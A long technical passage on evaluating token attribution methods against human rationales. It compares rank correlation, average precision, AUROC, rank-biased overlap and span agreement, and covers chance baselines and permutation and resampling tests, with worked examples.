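In the running example, the marked tokens rank 1st, 3rd, 7th and 12th. They have 16, 15, 12 and 8 unmarked tokens below them, which gives 51 concordant pairs and 13 discordant ones. Tau-b is (51 − 13) / √(64 × 190) = 0.34, and rho is 0.41. Each is 59% of its ceiling. If the same proportion of pairs were concordant in a 200-token text with four marks, tau-b would be only 0.12.

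Both coefficients reach the same percentage of their ceilings because, with yes-or-no marks and no ties in the attribution, tau-b and rho always contain the same information. Rho is about 1.2 times tau-b. Reporting both adds no information and does not test robustness. Dividing either by its ceiling gives (51 − 13) / (51 + 13) = 0.59, which is a rescaled version of AUROC, covered in the next section.

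The ceiling also makes it unfair to compare methods that score every token with methods that set most scores to zero. A method that gives its top four tokens a score of 1 and all others a score of 0 can reach a tau-b of 1, because its scores have the same form as the human marks. If only three of its four tokens are marked, its tau-b is 0.69, which is higher than the 0.58 for an attribution that ranks all four marked tokens at the top but gives every token a different score. Tau-b penalises the better attribution for ordering tokens that the person left tied. In the running example, setting the top four scores to 1 and the rest to 0 raises tau-b from 0.34 to 0.375. This equals kappa, because tau-b, rho, r and kappa are all equal when both sides use binary scores and choose the same number of tokens.

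Ties do not limit Pearson's r in the same way, but r depends on how a method divides its weight. A method that spreads its weight evenly over the four marked tokens has an r of 1, while one that puts all its weight on just one of them has an r of 0.46, even though neither gives any weight to an unmarked token. Since attributions usually concentrate on a few tokens, a low r against human marks may mean only that the method puts most of its weight on some of the marked tokens instead of spreading it over all of them.

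Texts without any marks are a problem here, as they are for kappa, because all these coefficients except tau-a are undefined if every token on one side has the same score. Software that averages over texts often drops such cases silently. For example, Deutsch and colleagues rounded the scores of a translation metric, Metric-X, into a few buckets. In many groups of translations, every score was then the same and the correlation was undefined. The average over the remaining groups rose by a large margin because the dropped groups tended to be the hardest.

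### Graded human data

Correlation is better suited to graded human data. For example, eye-trackers record how long people look at each word, and researchers can compare these times with a model's attention or attribution scores. *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025), a review, lists Spearman correlation (rho) among the standard methods for this comparison. *CogAdapt* (2026) uses rho to compare code models with recordings of programmers' brain activity, partly because the two sets of values don't need to share a scale.

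Gaze data still contains some ties. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), 24 people read pairs of responses to prompts and skipped about half of the words. These ties limit the correlation much less than yes-or-no marks do. If a reader skips 10 of 20 words and looks at each of the others for a different length of time, tau-b can reach 0.87 and rho can reach 0.94. The paper averages reading times where several people read the same text, which reduces the ties further. However, it compares models using the layer of each that correlates best with the human data, so its correlations are somewhat optimistic.

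With graded data, a gap between r and rho becomes informative. Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, trained a language model to predict the share of time programmers spend looking at each word of a program. They compared it with two earlier models, and compared each programmer with the others. These are the results for one of their three datasets, in which ten professionals read Java code. Cosine similarity, in the last column, is r computed without subtracting each list's mean.

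| Compared with programmers' gaze | r | rho | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model built for code | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Earlier model from computer vision | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| New model, not trained to raise r | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| New model, trained to raise r | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Other programmers | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

The top three models are almost tied on r, but rho for the new model is about twice that of the earlier code model, a difference that reporting only r would have hidden. All three are probably about equally good at identifying the words that programmers look at longest, while the new model is much better at ordering the rest.

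The two versions of the new model show why researchers should check a measure that nobody has optimised. In another of the datasets, adding r to the training objective raised r from 0.33 to 0.45 but raised rho only from 0.46 to 0.47. (All these correlations pool words from many programs and reading sessions, which can affect their size, as a later section explains.)

Cosine similarity barely separates the models, and its high values are misleading. Gaze times and attention weights are never negative, so their cosine cannot fall below zero. Two unrelated lists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) compared attention weights in image models with the importance of the same features and found a tau of about 0.05 but a cosine above 0.7 for most images. Unrelated scores could easily produce a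 cosine that high, so it is not evidence of agreement.

The choice between r and rho matters less when human and model scores are both spread widely over a text, without a long tail of near-zero scores. In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) compared the reading times of 12 people with attention traced through all the layers of BERT and similar models. For most sentence lengths, rho was around 0.6 for film reviews and between 0.4 and 0.6 for Wikipedia sentences, and the Pearson correlations hardly differed. The entropy of the human data, which measures how evenly people spread their reading time, was about 3.4 bits, not far below the 4.1 bits of a perfectly even spread.

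Graded measurements such as reading time don't necessarily capture people's reasons, because people look longer at long and unusual words whatever the task. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, the time people spent on a word had an average correlation of 0.43 with its length. Brandl and colleagues found that, for film reviews, a word's rarity in British English correlated with reading time more strongly than the attention of any of the Transformer models they tested.

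## Scoring a whole ranking against marked words

Most human rationales are yes-or-no marks rather than reading times. Scoring an attribution against these marks with F1 or kappa requires choosing a cut-off k. Tau and rho don't require one, but ties among the human marks keep them well below 1. Average precision and AUROC also use the whole ranking without a cut-off, and they reach 1 whenever every marked token ranks above every unmarked one.

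### Average precision

To calculate average precision (AP), go down the ranking and stop at each marked token. At each stop, work out precision, the share of tokens so far that the person marked, and then average these values. In the running example the stops are at ranks 1, 3, 7 and 12:

AP = (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/7 + 4/12) / 4 = 0.61

Some papers average this score over many texts and report the mean average precision, or MAP. Others report AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the cut-off moves down the ranking. DeYoung and colleagues chose AUPRC for models that score tokens rather than select them.

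AP and AUPRC can differ slightly because AP is the area under a curve drawn in steps, while some programs compute AUPRC by joining the points with straight lines. Straight lines give 0.57 in the running example. The score for a random order also depends on how the curve is drawn, and *On the Null Distribution of the Precision and Recall Curve* derives it for several methods. A paper that reports AUPRC should state how it drew the curve.

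### What a random order scores

The expected average precision (AP) of a random order is higher than prevalence, as Bestgen (2015) showed in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*. Researchers usually assume the two are equal, which would give a baseline of 0.20 in the running example. With two marked tokens out of five, prevalence is 0.40, but the average AP over all ten possible arrangements is 0.593. AP is higher because it measures precision only at ranks that hold a marked token, and each of those tokens counts towards its own precision.

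The exact value follows in a few steps. Suppose a person marked m of n tokens and the order is random.

1. Rank i holds a marked token with probability m/n.
2. If it does, an average of (i − 1)(m − 1)/(n − 1) of the i − 1 tokens above it are also marked.
3. The expected precision at that stop is therefore [1 + (i − 1)(m − 1)/(n − 1)] / i.
4. Multiplying by m/n, adding over all ranks and dividing by the m stops gives the expected AP.

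expected AP = (1/n) × [H_n + ((m − 1)/(n − 1)) × (n − H_n)]

Here H_n is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about 3.60 for 20 tokens. Resta (2012), in *On the Expected Average Precision of the Random Ranker*, had already found a closed form. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2026), in *Average precision at cutoff k under random rankings*, proved one that also covers rankings cut off at k.

| Tokens marked | Prevalence | Expected AP of a random order |
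|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 4 of 20 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 40 of 200 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 4 of 200 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Bestgen found that the error from using prevalence as the baseline falls below 0.01 once there are at least 600 items. Average text length in the ERASER benchmark ranges from 16 tokens in e-SNLI to 4,761 in a set of articles on clinical trials. Prevalence is therefore a good enough baseline for the articles but a poor one for e-SNLI.

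Raw values of AP therefore mean different things in different datasets. An AP of 0.35 is barely better than a random order if a person marked 4 of 20 tokens, but it is eight times the random score if the person marked 4 of 200. The same correction that turns F1 into kappa puts them on a common scale:

adjusted AP = (AP − expected AP) / (1 − expected AP)

The running example's adjusted score is (0.61 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.43. The AP of 0.35 becomes 0.06 in the short text and 0.32 in the long one. Length and prevalence also vary within a dataset, so researchers should adjust each text's score before averaging.

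The correction makes some published results look weaker. In Zaman and Belinkov's comparison with e-SNLI highlights, Input × Gradient had a mean average precision of 0.395 when it kept the sign, and LIME had 0.407. For a typical e-SNLI item with four marked tokens, a random order scores 0.30 if the item has 21 tokens and 0.37 if it has 16. If their texts were similar, both methods did only slightly better than a random order.

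Manzhos and colleagues also derived the variance of AP for random orders. In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.135. About 4% of random orders reach an AP of 0.61, while about 16% of random selections match the attribution's F1 of 0.50. The whole ranking is stronger evidence than the top 4 because it also reflects that the other two marked tokens came 7th and 12th rather than, say, 15th and 19th.

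Tied scores can affect AP as well, depending on how the software handles them. If a method gives every token the same score, software that treats tied tokens as one group gives it an AP equal to prevalence, 0.20, while software that breaks ties at random gives it 0.31 on average. This matters for any method that sets most scores to zero.

### AUROC and its link to rank correlation

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen marked token outranks a randomly chosen unmarked one. Tau-b compares the same pairs. In the running example, the marked token ranks higher in 51 of the 64 pairs, so AUROC is 51/64 = 0.80. AUROC is convenient because a random order averages 0.50 whatever the text length or prevalence.

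If C pairs are concordant and D discordant, AUROC is C/(C + D), and so:

2 × AUROC − 1 = (C − D) / (C + D) = (51 − 13) / 64 = 0.59

If the attribution has no ties, 2 × AUROC − 1 equals tau-b or rho divided by its tie ceiling, the highest value it can reach given the ties in the human marks. Reporting either one alongside AUROC then adds no information. Readers can also use this relation to convert older results to AUROC. For example, a tau-b of 0.34 with 4 of 20 tokens marked and a tau-b of 0.12 with 4 of 200 marked both correspond to an AUROC of about 0.80.

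AUROC counts a tied pair as half a success. If the method in the running example had given its top four tokens a score of 1 and the rest 0, AUROC would fall from 0.80 to 0.69, whereas tau-b would rise. AUROC is more sensible here, because discarding a mostly correct order should not improve a score.

### High AUROC with nothing marked at the top

AUROC gives every pair of tokens the same weight, and in a long text most pairs involve words far down the ranking. The four attributions below are each scored against four marked tokens.

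| Ranks of the marked tokens | Text length | AUROC | AP | Adjusted AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 7, 12 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 1, 18, 19, 20 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 1, 3, 7, 12 | 200 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 39, 40, 41, 42 | 200 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The first and last rows have almost the same AUROC, but in the last row the 38 highest-scoring words are all unmarked, so someone looking at a heatmap would see no sign of the human's reasons. AUROC is still 0.81 because the marked words outrank the other 158 unmarked words.

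Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend checking the areas under both the ROC and precision-recall curves when there is no fixed threshold, but relying mainly on the precision-recall area. They also call AUROC sensitive to class imbalance, which could mislead readers because its chance value stays at 0.50 however rare the marks are. Rarity affects how much readers can infer from a given AUROC about the top of the ranking.

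AP has the opposite bias. In the second row, the attribution ranks one marked token first and the other three last. AP is still above its chance value of 0.31 because the first token contributes a precision of 1, but AUROC is 0.25, far below its chance value of 0.5. Which score to use depends on whether ranking one marked token first is enough for the purpose at hand.

Filler words also raise AUROC. Adding five punctuation marks at the bottom of the running example's ranking raises it from 0.80 to 0.85. Raw AP stays at 0.61, but adjusted AP rises from 0.43 to 0.47 because the random score drops.

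### Rank-biased overlap

Annotators sometimes also rank a few of the marked words by importance. AP and AUROC ignore that order. *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) introduces rank-biased overlap (RBO), a measure for comparing ranked lists that may be incomplete or share only some members, such as the results of two search engines.

RBO compares the top word of each list, then the top two, then the top three, and so on. The agreement at depth d, written A_d, is the number of words that both top-d lists contain, divided by d. RBO is a weighted average of these agreements:

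RBO = (1 − p) × (A_1 + p × A_2 + p² × A_3 + …)

Here p is the persistence (not prevalence), a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. It is the probability that an imagined reader, who starts by comparing the lists at depth 1, continues from each rank to the next. On average, this reader gets about 3 words deep if p is 0.68 and 10 words deep if p is 0.90. Because real lists end, papers usually report an extrapolated version, which assumes that the agreement at the end of the lists would continue.

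### The trilingual sentiment study

In *Are Multilingual Sentiment Models Equally Right for the Right Reasons?*, Jørgensen, Caccavale and colleagues (2022) proposed RBO for human rationales. They took 250 English sentences from film reviews, machine-translated them into Danish and Italian, and corrected the translations by hand. Native speakers marked the spans that supported the positive or negative label, and separately ranked up to five words per sentence by importance, with an average of about three.

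The two annotators for each language agreed with a kappa of 0.64 to 0.73. In a small check, people guessed the label correctly for 82% of examples with the marked words highlighted and 70% without highlighting.

They argued that RBO was suitable because a person's list is short and stops at an arbitrary point, while an attribution ranks every word. Ordinary correlation coefficients require two complete rankings and do not give the top words extra weight. They set persistence to 0.68, which puts 86% of the weight on the first three ranks.

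They fine-tuned the multilingual models mBERT and XLM-R on one language or all three, and computed attributions with SHAP and LIME. They compared the attributions with the marked spans using AUROC, and with the ranked words using RBO.

| Language of the test sentences | SHAP, AUROC | LIME, AUROC | SHAP, RBO | LIME, RBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.689 | 0.662 | 0.509 | 0.520 |
| Italian | 0.692 | 0.672 | 0.490 | 0.517 |
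| Danish | 0.674 | 0.647 | 0.485 | 0.496 |

In every language, SHAP scores higher on AUROC and LIME scores higher on RBO. Jørgensen and colleagues took this to mean that SHAP is better at finding the spans and LIME is slightly better at ranking. They may be right, but the two columns use different measures and different human data, so we can't tell from the table which difference caused the reversal.

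Another possible cause is the scale of LIME's scores, which Jørgensen and colleagues found varied from sentence to sentence. Rescaling the scores sentence by sentence made LIME 1.5 to 3.7 percentage points more accurate at predicting which words people had marked. If the AUROC values pooled tokens from all the sentences, these differences in scale would have lowered LIME's AUROC, even though they don't affect how it ranks words within a sentence. Calculating AUROC separately for each sentence avoids this.

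Danish has the lowest score in all four columns, and the study concluded that multilingual models are not equally right for the right reasons across languages. Sentence length doesn't explain the gap, since Danish and English sentences both averaged 17 words. Differences between annotators could explain some of it, because the same two people did not mark all three languages. Agreement with the human annotations correlated only weakly with model accuracy (0.06 to 0.15).

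### What an RBO of 0.50 means

The average RBO in the study was 0.50, which Jørgensen and colleagues described as fair agreement because it lies between the scores for disjoint and identical lists. They gave no score for a random ranking. If a person ranks three words and a method's top five come from a random order, the expected score is about 0.15 for a 17-word sentence and 0.49 for a 5-word one. Some of the study's sentences were as short as three words, so its random baseline was probably somewhat above 0.15. The methods clearly beat chance overall, but on a very short sentence a random ranking would also score about 0.50.

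Two lists can also easily reach 0.50 with little agreement. According to *A Probabilistic Account of the Uncertainty Due to Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Chládek, 2025), a shared word's contribution to RBO at a given persistence depends only on the worse of its two ranks. A word that both lists rank first contributes 0.26 at a persistence of 0.90, 0.40 at 0.80 and 0.54 at 0.68. At 0.68, two five-word lists that agree on the top word and share no others score 0.55 in the extrapolated version, more than the study's average.

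The random score has a simple form when both sides rank all n words of a text. The expected agreement at depth d is d/n, and so:

expected RBO = (1 − pⁿ) / (n × (1 − p))

| Persistence | 20 words | 200 words | 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

In *Average Rank-Biased Overlap between independent rankings*, Dragnev points out that RBO is hard to interpret without a reference value, and simulates unrelated rankings to supply one. Most of the simulations used 1,000 items, where chance hardly affects the score. Its effect is much larger for sentences, since two unrelated rankings of 20 words score 0.64 on average at a persistence of 0.95.

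Persistence can also decide which method scores higher. Suppose a person ranks five words. Method A puts the person's top word first, then fills the next four places with words the person did not rank. Method B returns the same five words as the person and keeps the last four in order, but moves the top word to fifth place.

| Persistence | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
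| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.81 |

Both values of persistence are valid. A value of 0.68 puts most of the weight on the single most important word, while 0.90 spreads it over the whole list. A researcher could pick the winner by trying several values and reporting one, so researchers should choose the value before they see the results. Jørgensen and colleagues at least based theirs on how many words people ranked.

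### RBO with yes-or-no marks

RBO works poorly when people mark words without ranking them, because the marked words are tied with each other and so are the unmarked ones. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) describes three ways to handle ties. Each gives the running example a different score at a persistence of 0.68.

| Treatment | Meaning of a tie | RBO |
|---|---|---|
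| RBO^w | The tied words really share a rank | 0.45 |
| RBO^a | The order is unknown, so average over all possible orders | 0.36 |
| RBO^b | The order is unknown, so also correct for the lost information | 0.50 |

The average in the second row covers a wide range of possible values. RBO would be 0.74 if the person's unstated order matched the attribution's as closely as possible, and 0.18 if it were the reverse. Chládek notes that this uncertainty does not shrink as the rankings get longer, unlike the uncertainty from words that a list leaves out.

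Corsi and Urbano advise against breaking ties by an arbitrary rule such as document ID, because this puts tied items in the same order in both rankings and inflates the score. With text, the equivalent mistake is to sort tied words by their position in the sentence. Corsi and Urbano recommend RBO^a when the order of tied items is unknown and no correction for lost information is wanted. RBO^a follows an older approach in which one ranking serves as the reference, as a human rationale does.

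Even then, the raw score has to be compared with the score for a random order and the highest attainable score. In the running example, raising persistence from 0.68 to 0.90 raises RBO^a from 0.36 to 0.57, but it also raises the random-order score from 0.16 to 0.44 and the highest attainable score from 0.55 to 0.71. As a share of the distance from random to best, the result falls slightly, from 0.52 to 0.49. Average precision also gives more weight to the top of the ranking, but its maximum is 1 and it has no persistence parameter to set, so it is the better choice for yes-or-no marks.

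### Which measure suits which data

The right measure depends on what the annotators provided and what the researcher wants to know. Each measure has a typical failure that is easy to check for.

| Human data | Question | Measure | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked words | Are the marked words near the top? | Adjusted average precision | It is above 0 while AUROC is below 0.50, so one or two top words account for the score |
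| Marked words | Does the method separate marked from unmarked words across the whole ranking? | AUROC | It is high, but the top-ranked words include no marked ones |
| Marked words | Do the highlights a user would see match the human's? | F1 and kappa | The better method changes with k |
| A short list ranked by importance | Do both sides put the same words first? | RBO | The better method changes with persistence, or shuffled scores do nearly as well |
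| A value for every word, such as reading time | Do the two sets of values rise and fall together? | Spearman's rho and Pearson's r | The two differ widely |

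## Choosing a baseline and testing whether a score beats it

The chance values in the previous sections assume that an unrelated attribution selects tokens at random, so that "the" is as likely a choice as "horrendous". This baseline is weak because annotators mostly mark nouns, verbs and adjectives, often in unbroken phrases. An attribution method that favours the same kinds of words for reasons unrelated to the prediction will beat random tokens without explaining the prediction. A good baseline has the same biases that the researcher wants to rule out as the cause of the agreement.

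### Attributions have preferences of their own

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, measured such preferences by giving classifiers a task that no model could learn. Each text was a random sequence of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with a random label. They trained ten copies each of BERT and the newer ModernBERT, none of which did better than chance, and recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked first. A token's position and type held no information about the label, so a method without preferences would rank every position first equally often.

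On the sequences of full stops and commas, plain gradients had a position bias of 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where 0 means an even spread over positions and 1 is the maximum distance from it. For ModernBERT, they strongly favoured the start of the text. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.11 and 0.16 but showed some preference for full stops over commas. Across the artificial datasets, ModernBERT tended to have less position bias than BERT and more bias towards particular tokens. The hardest baseline to beat may therefore differ between models.

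These biases also appear in ordinary language. In a second experiment, Kamp, Bakker and Blok joined three sentences into one text and included all six orders, so every sentence appeared equally often in each position. The models could now do the task, detecting causal statements, with an F1 above 0.98. BERT's attributions still leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially in texts with no causal statement.

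### The precedent from image saliency

Researchers who predict where people look in images faced this problem long ago. People tend to look near the center of a photograph, whatever it shows. Ordinary AUC (also called AUROC) compares the locations people looked at with all other locations, so a model that always predicts the center scores well. *Deep Gaze I* (2014) reports an AUC of 78.31% for center bias alone, compared with 84.40% for its own neural network.

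Shuffled AUC takes its negative examples from places where people looked in other images, and most of these are also near the center. A center-only model therefore scores 50%, because it predicts where people looked in this image no better than where they looked in others. Deep Gaze I scores 71.69%. Vision researchers usually credit this correction for center bias to Tatler, Baddeley and Gilchrist (2005), in *Visual correlates of fixation selection*.

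The correction has drawbacks. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) explains that shuffled AUC penalises a model for including center bias, even though people do look at the center. *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) adds that one location on an object can be a positive example while a neighbouring location on the same object is a negative one. Both problems also apply to text. If the last sentence of a review usually contains the verdict, and the model relies on that sentence, a position-matched baseline unfairly lowers the attribution's score. Researchers should therefore report the ordinary score alongside the corrected one.

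### Stronger baselines for text

The simplest improvement is to replace random tokens with random spans of the same length as the human's. Suppose the four marked tokens in the running example form one phrase, at least three tokens from either end. A random four-token span has 17 possible starting points and shares 0.94 tokens with the phrase on average, only slightly more than the 0.8 for random tokens. But it shares three or more tokens 18% of the time, compared with 1.3% for random tokens. The difference matters most for scores with a threshold, such as IoU-F1.

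A second kind of baseline uses only the words. The researcher calculates how often annotators mark each word class, or each word, in the training texts and ranks the test tokens by that rate. Ranking tokens by their rarity in everyday language is even simpler, and it can be hard to beat, as it was with the reading times for film reviews. On Wikipedia sentences, however, BERT did better than all the other models that Brandl and colleagues tested.

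A baseline can also use position alone, ranking tokens by how often annotators mark that part of a text. In e-SNLI, this can be enough to produce high agreement. Annotators were allowed to mark words only in the hypothesis of a neutral pair, so a rule that always selects hypothesis words has a large advantage.

The table below compares the F1 of 0.50 from the running example with four of these baselines. The last column applies the same correction as kappa, but uses each baseline's F1 in place of the random F1.

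| Baseline | Assumption about the text | Average F1 | Shares two or more tokens | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four random tokens | None | 0.20 | 16% | 0.375 |
| One random four-token span | The marks form one phrase, away from the ends | 0.24 | 29% | 0.35 |
| Four random content words | The text has 10 content words, including all 4 marked ones | 0.40 | 55% | 0.17 |
| Four random hypothesis words | The text is a neutral e-SNLI pair with a 7-word hypothesis | 0.57 | 89% | −0.17 |

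The attribution is the same in every row. It looks moderately good compared with random tokens, but a rule that blindly picks hypothesis words would beat it.

AUROC allows a similar correction. Suppose the six unmarked content words rank 2nd, 4th, 5th, 6th, 8th and 10th. Comparing the marked tokens only with these six words leaves 24 pairs, and the marked token ranks higher in 13 of them, so AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.54. Most of the original score came from ranking content words above words like "the" and "of", a real but modest achievement. Whether it deserves credit depends on the question. A sentiment model may have learned to rely on adjectives, and a comparison with a baseline matched on word class gives no credit for that, because it tests only whether the attribution picked the right adjectives.

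Moving a rationale from another text controls for several preferences at once and is the closest equivalent of shuffled AUC. The researcher takes the human marks from a text of similar length with the same label, places them at the same positions in the current text, and scores the attribution against them. Averaging these scores over many other texts gives the baseline. The moved marks keep the typical number, position and grouping of human marks but are no longer connected to the words. If an attribution agrees with them as well as it agrees with the real marks, its agreement reflects where people tend to mark rather than anything specific to this text. Some moved marks will land on words the person also marked, which makes the baseline slightly too strict.

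The remaining baseline applies the same attribution method to a network with the same design as the model but random weights. Because this network has learned nothing, any agreement beyond that of randomly chosen tokens must come from the network's design or the attribution method. A less drastic version keeps the general language training but trains the model on shuffled labels, which isolates what the real labels contributed.

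Brandl and colleagues made this kind of comparison with eye-tracking data. Training BERT on sentiment or relation extraction did not significantly change how well its attention matched the gaze of people doing the same task, so the agreement probably had little to do with either task. Their method of tracing attention may also be too insensitive to detect the effect of training, because it gave similar correlations whether they started from an early, middle or late layer.

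### A random baseline matched for size

Some explanations select pairs of words or phrases instead of single words. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares three types of explanation on natural language inference and fact-checking: single tokens, pairs of tokens with one from each part of the input, and pairs of spans. A pair of spans contains more words than a single token, so comparing the top explanation of each type would favour the spans. The paper therefore uses enough explanations of each type to cover the same number of distinct tokens.

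Their random baseline follows the same principle. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a thesis that reprints the study, describes the baseline as drawing tokens, token pairs or span pairs at random. The number drawn matches the average number of tokens per text in the span explanations. Random spans are a fair baseline for span explanations because people tend to mark phrases, which benefits both.

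The single-token explanations (SHAP-style scores, attention and Integrated Gradients, among others) often agreed with human marks less than the random baseline did. Span and token pairs did better. An attribution that does worse than random selection must tend to score unmarked words above marked ones. Without the baseline, its average precision would have looked like weak but positive agreement.

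Matching the average number of tokens is only a partial control. If the span explanations cover 4 tokens in one text and 16 in another, the baseline uses 10 for both. Matching the number in each text would fix this. The baseline also doesn't control for word class, so span explanations could beat it by containing more nouns and verbs.

### Permuting within texts and resampling whole texts

A permutation test shows whether the agreement could easily have arisen if attribution and marks were unrelated within each text. It takes four steps.

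1. Calculate the agreement score for each text and average the scores.
2. Shuffle the attribution scores among the tokens of each text and calculate the average again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 9,999 times.
4. Count the shuffles that did at least as well as the real attribution, add one, and divide by 10,000. The result is the p-value.

Full shuffling tests the attribution against random tokens, and restricting the shuffle gives a stronger baseline. Swapping scores only between words of the same class controls for word class, which raises the p-value for the top 4 from 0.16 to 0.55 in the running example. Rotating the scores keeps runs of high scores together. Each score moves the same number of places, and those at the end return to the start. A 20-token text has only 20 rotations, so its p-value cannot be below 0.05, but combining rotations over many texts can give a lower one.

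A small p-value rules out only the process that the shuffle simulates. Kamp, Bakker and Blok compared their ten training runs with ten imaginary models that each ranked a random position first. For every combination of model, method and dataset, the real runs differed from one another more than the imaginary ones did. This rules out uniformly random attributions, but it doesn't show that the runs share one bias, because the test detected larger differences between runs. The evidence for a shared bias is that it remains when the ten runs are added together.

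Resampling estimates how much the average score would change with another set of texts. The researcher draws texts at random from the dataset, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, then calculates its average score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form a 95% confidence interval. To test whether the attribution beats a baseline, the researcher resamples the difference between their scores on each text.

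Resampling should draw whole texts rather than single tokens, because tokens in the same text are not independent. The same person marked them, people tend to mark whole phrases, and each token in the top-k leaves one fewer place for the others. Suppose a dataset has 100 texts of 20 tokens each, and the results for any two tokens in the same text correlate at 0.1. The variance of the average is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times what it would be for 2,000 independent tokens. A confidence interval that treated the tokens as independent would be too narrow by a factor of about √2.9, or 1.7.

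Texts can also be related. Demszky and Hill (2022) published 1,660 transcripts of mathematics lessons given by 317 teachers in *The NCTE Transcripts*. Lessons by the same teacher resemble each other, so they grouped the data by teacher when they calculated standard errors. The equivalent here would be to resample teachers, keeping all of each teacher's lessons together.

### How pooling can create a correlation

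Pooling tokens across texts can inflate a correlation or AUROC, as it can kappa, and can show agreement even when there is none within any single text. In this example, the attribution scores in each text add up to 1, as they do for many methods.

| | Short text | Long text |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4 | 20 |
| Scores of the marked tokens | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.06, 0.04 |
| Scores of the unmarked tokens | 0.30, 0.20 | nine at 0.06, nine at 0.04 |
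| Pearson's r | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Within each text, the scores contain no information about which tokens the person marked. Pooling the 24 tokens still gives an r of 0.38 and an AUROC of 0.70, but only because the texts differ in length. The person marked half of the short text and a tenth of the long one, and tokens in the short text have higher scores because fewer of them share the total.

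The right permutation test shuffles scores within each text and then pools them. This gives an average AUROC of 0.70, the same as the real result, which therefore does not beat the baseline. Shuffling scores across both texts gives an average of 0.50, which would wrongly make the pooled 0.70 look better than chance.

Gaze studies often report pooled correlations. Su and McMillan's correlations for programmers combine words from many programs, so differences between programs may have raised or lowered them. Brandl and colleagues calculated their correlations in two ways, partly to separate the importance of individual words from the effects of sentence length.

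Pooled AUROC is appropriate for a tool that uses one threshold for all texts, such as one that highlights every word scoring above 0.1, because it measures how well such thresholds would work. For most questions about explanations, though, the average of per-text scores is better.

| Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Shuffle scores within each text | Is the agreement more than the chosen baseline would produce? |
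| Resample whole texts | How much could the result change with other texts of the same kind? |
| Average the scores of individual texts | How well do attribution and marks agree in a typical text? |
| Pool all tokens and score once | How well would one threshold work across the collection? |

### Agreement on spans

Token scores ignore where a marked phrase begins and ends, so token agreement is perfect even when one annotator marks a phrase as a single reason and another marks the same words as two. Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, offers coefficients for when annotators must find the units themselves, a task content analysts call unitizing. Two of these coefficients apply to rationales without categories.

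The coefficient |uα compares the lengths of marked and unmarked text. It equals ordinary alpha when length is measured in words and every marked unit is one word long. It adjusts only slightly for longer units, and it treats two adjacent units the same as one long unit.

Uα compares whole units and ignores the text that both annotators left unmarked. When two units overlap, their disagreement is the number of words that belong to only one of them. For units of length a and b, the expected disagreement is (a² + b²) / (a + b), which is roughly the average disagreement over all positions where the units overlap. As with alpha, the coefficient is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement.

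If the human rationale and the model attribution in the running example each consist of one four-word phrase, the expected disagreement for Uα is (16 + 16) / 8 = 4 words.

| Words the phrases share | \|uα | Uα |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.50 |

When two four-word phrases share two words, Uα is zero because phrases that overlap by chance share about that many. Uα would still be zero in a 200-word text, but |uα would rise to 0.49 because two unrelated phrases would rarely overlap in a text that long. Uα is not always the stricter of the two. In one of Krippendorff's examples, with nine units of different lengths, Uα is 0.515 when it ignores categories and |uα is 0.337.

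Uα is suitable when annotators mark whole phrases, sentences or arguments and their agreement on the boundaries matters. It also suits models that select spans directly. Most attribution methods score individual tokens, and turning those scores into spans requires a threshold and a rule for joining neighbours, either of which can change the result. Token-level agreement measures are therefore preferable for these methods. Papers that report Uα should cite the version, since Krippendorff withdrew an earlier formula after other researchers found it insensitive to some disagreements.

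### An audit of one low overlap

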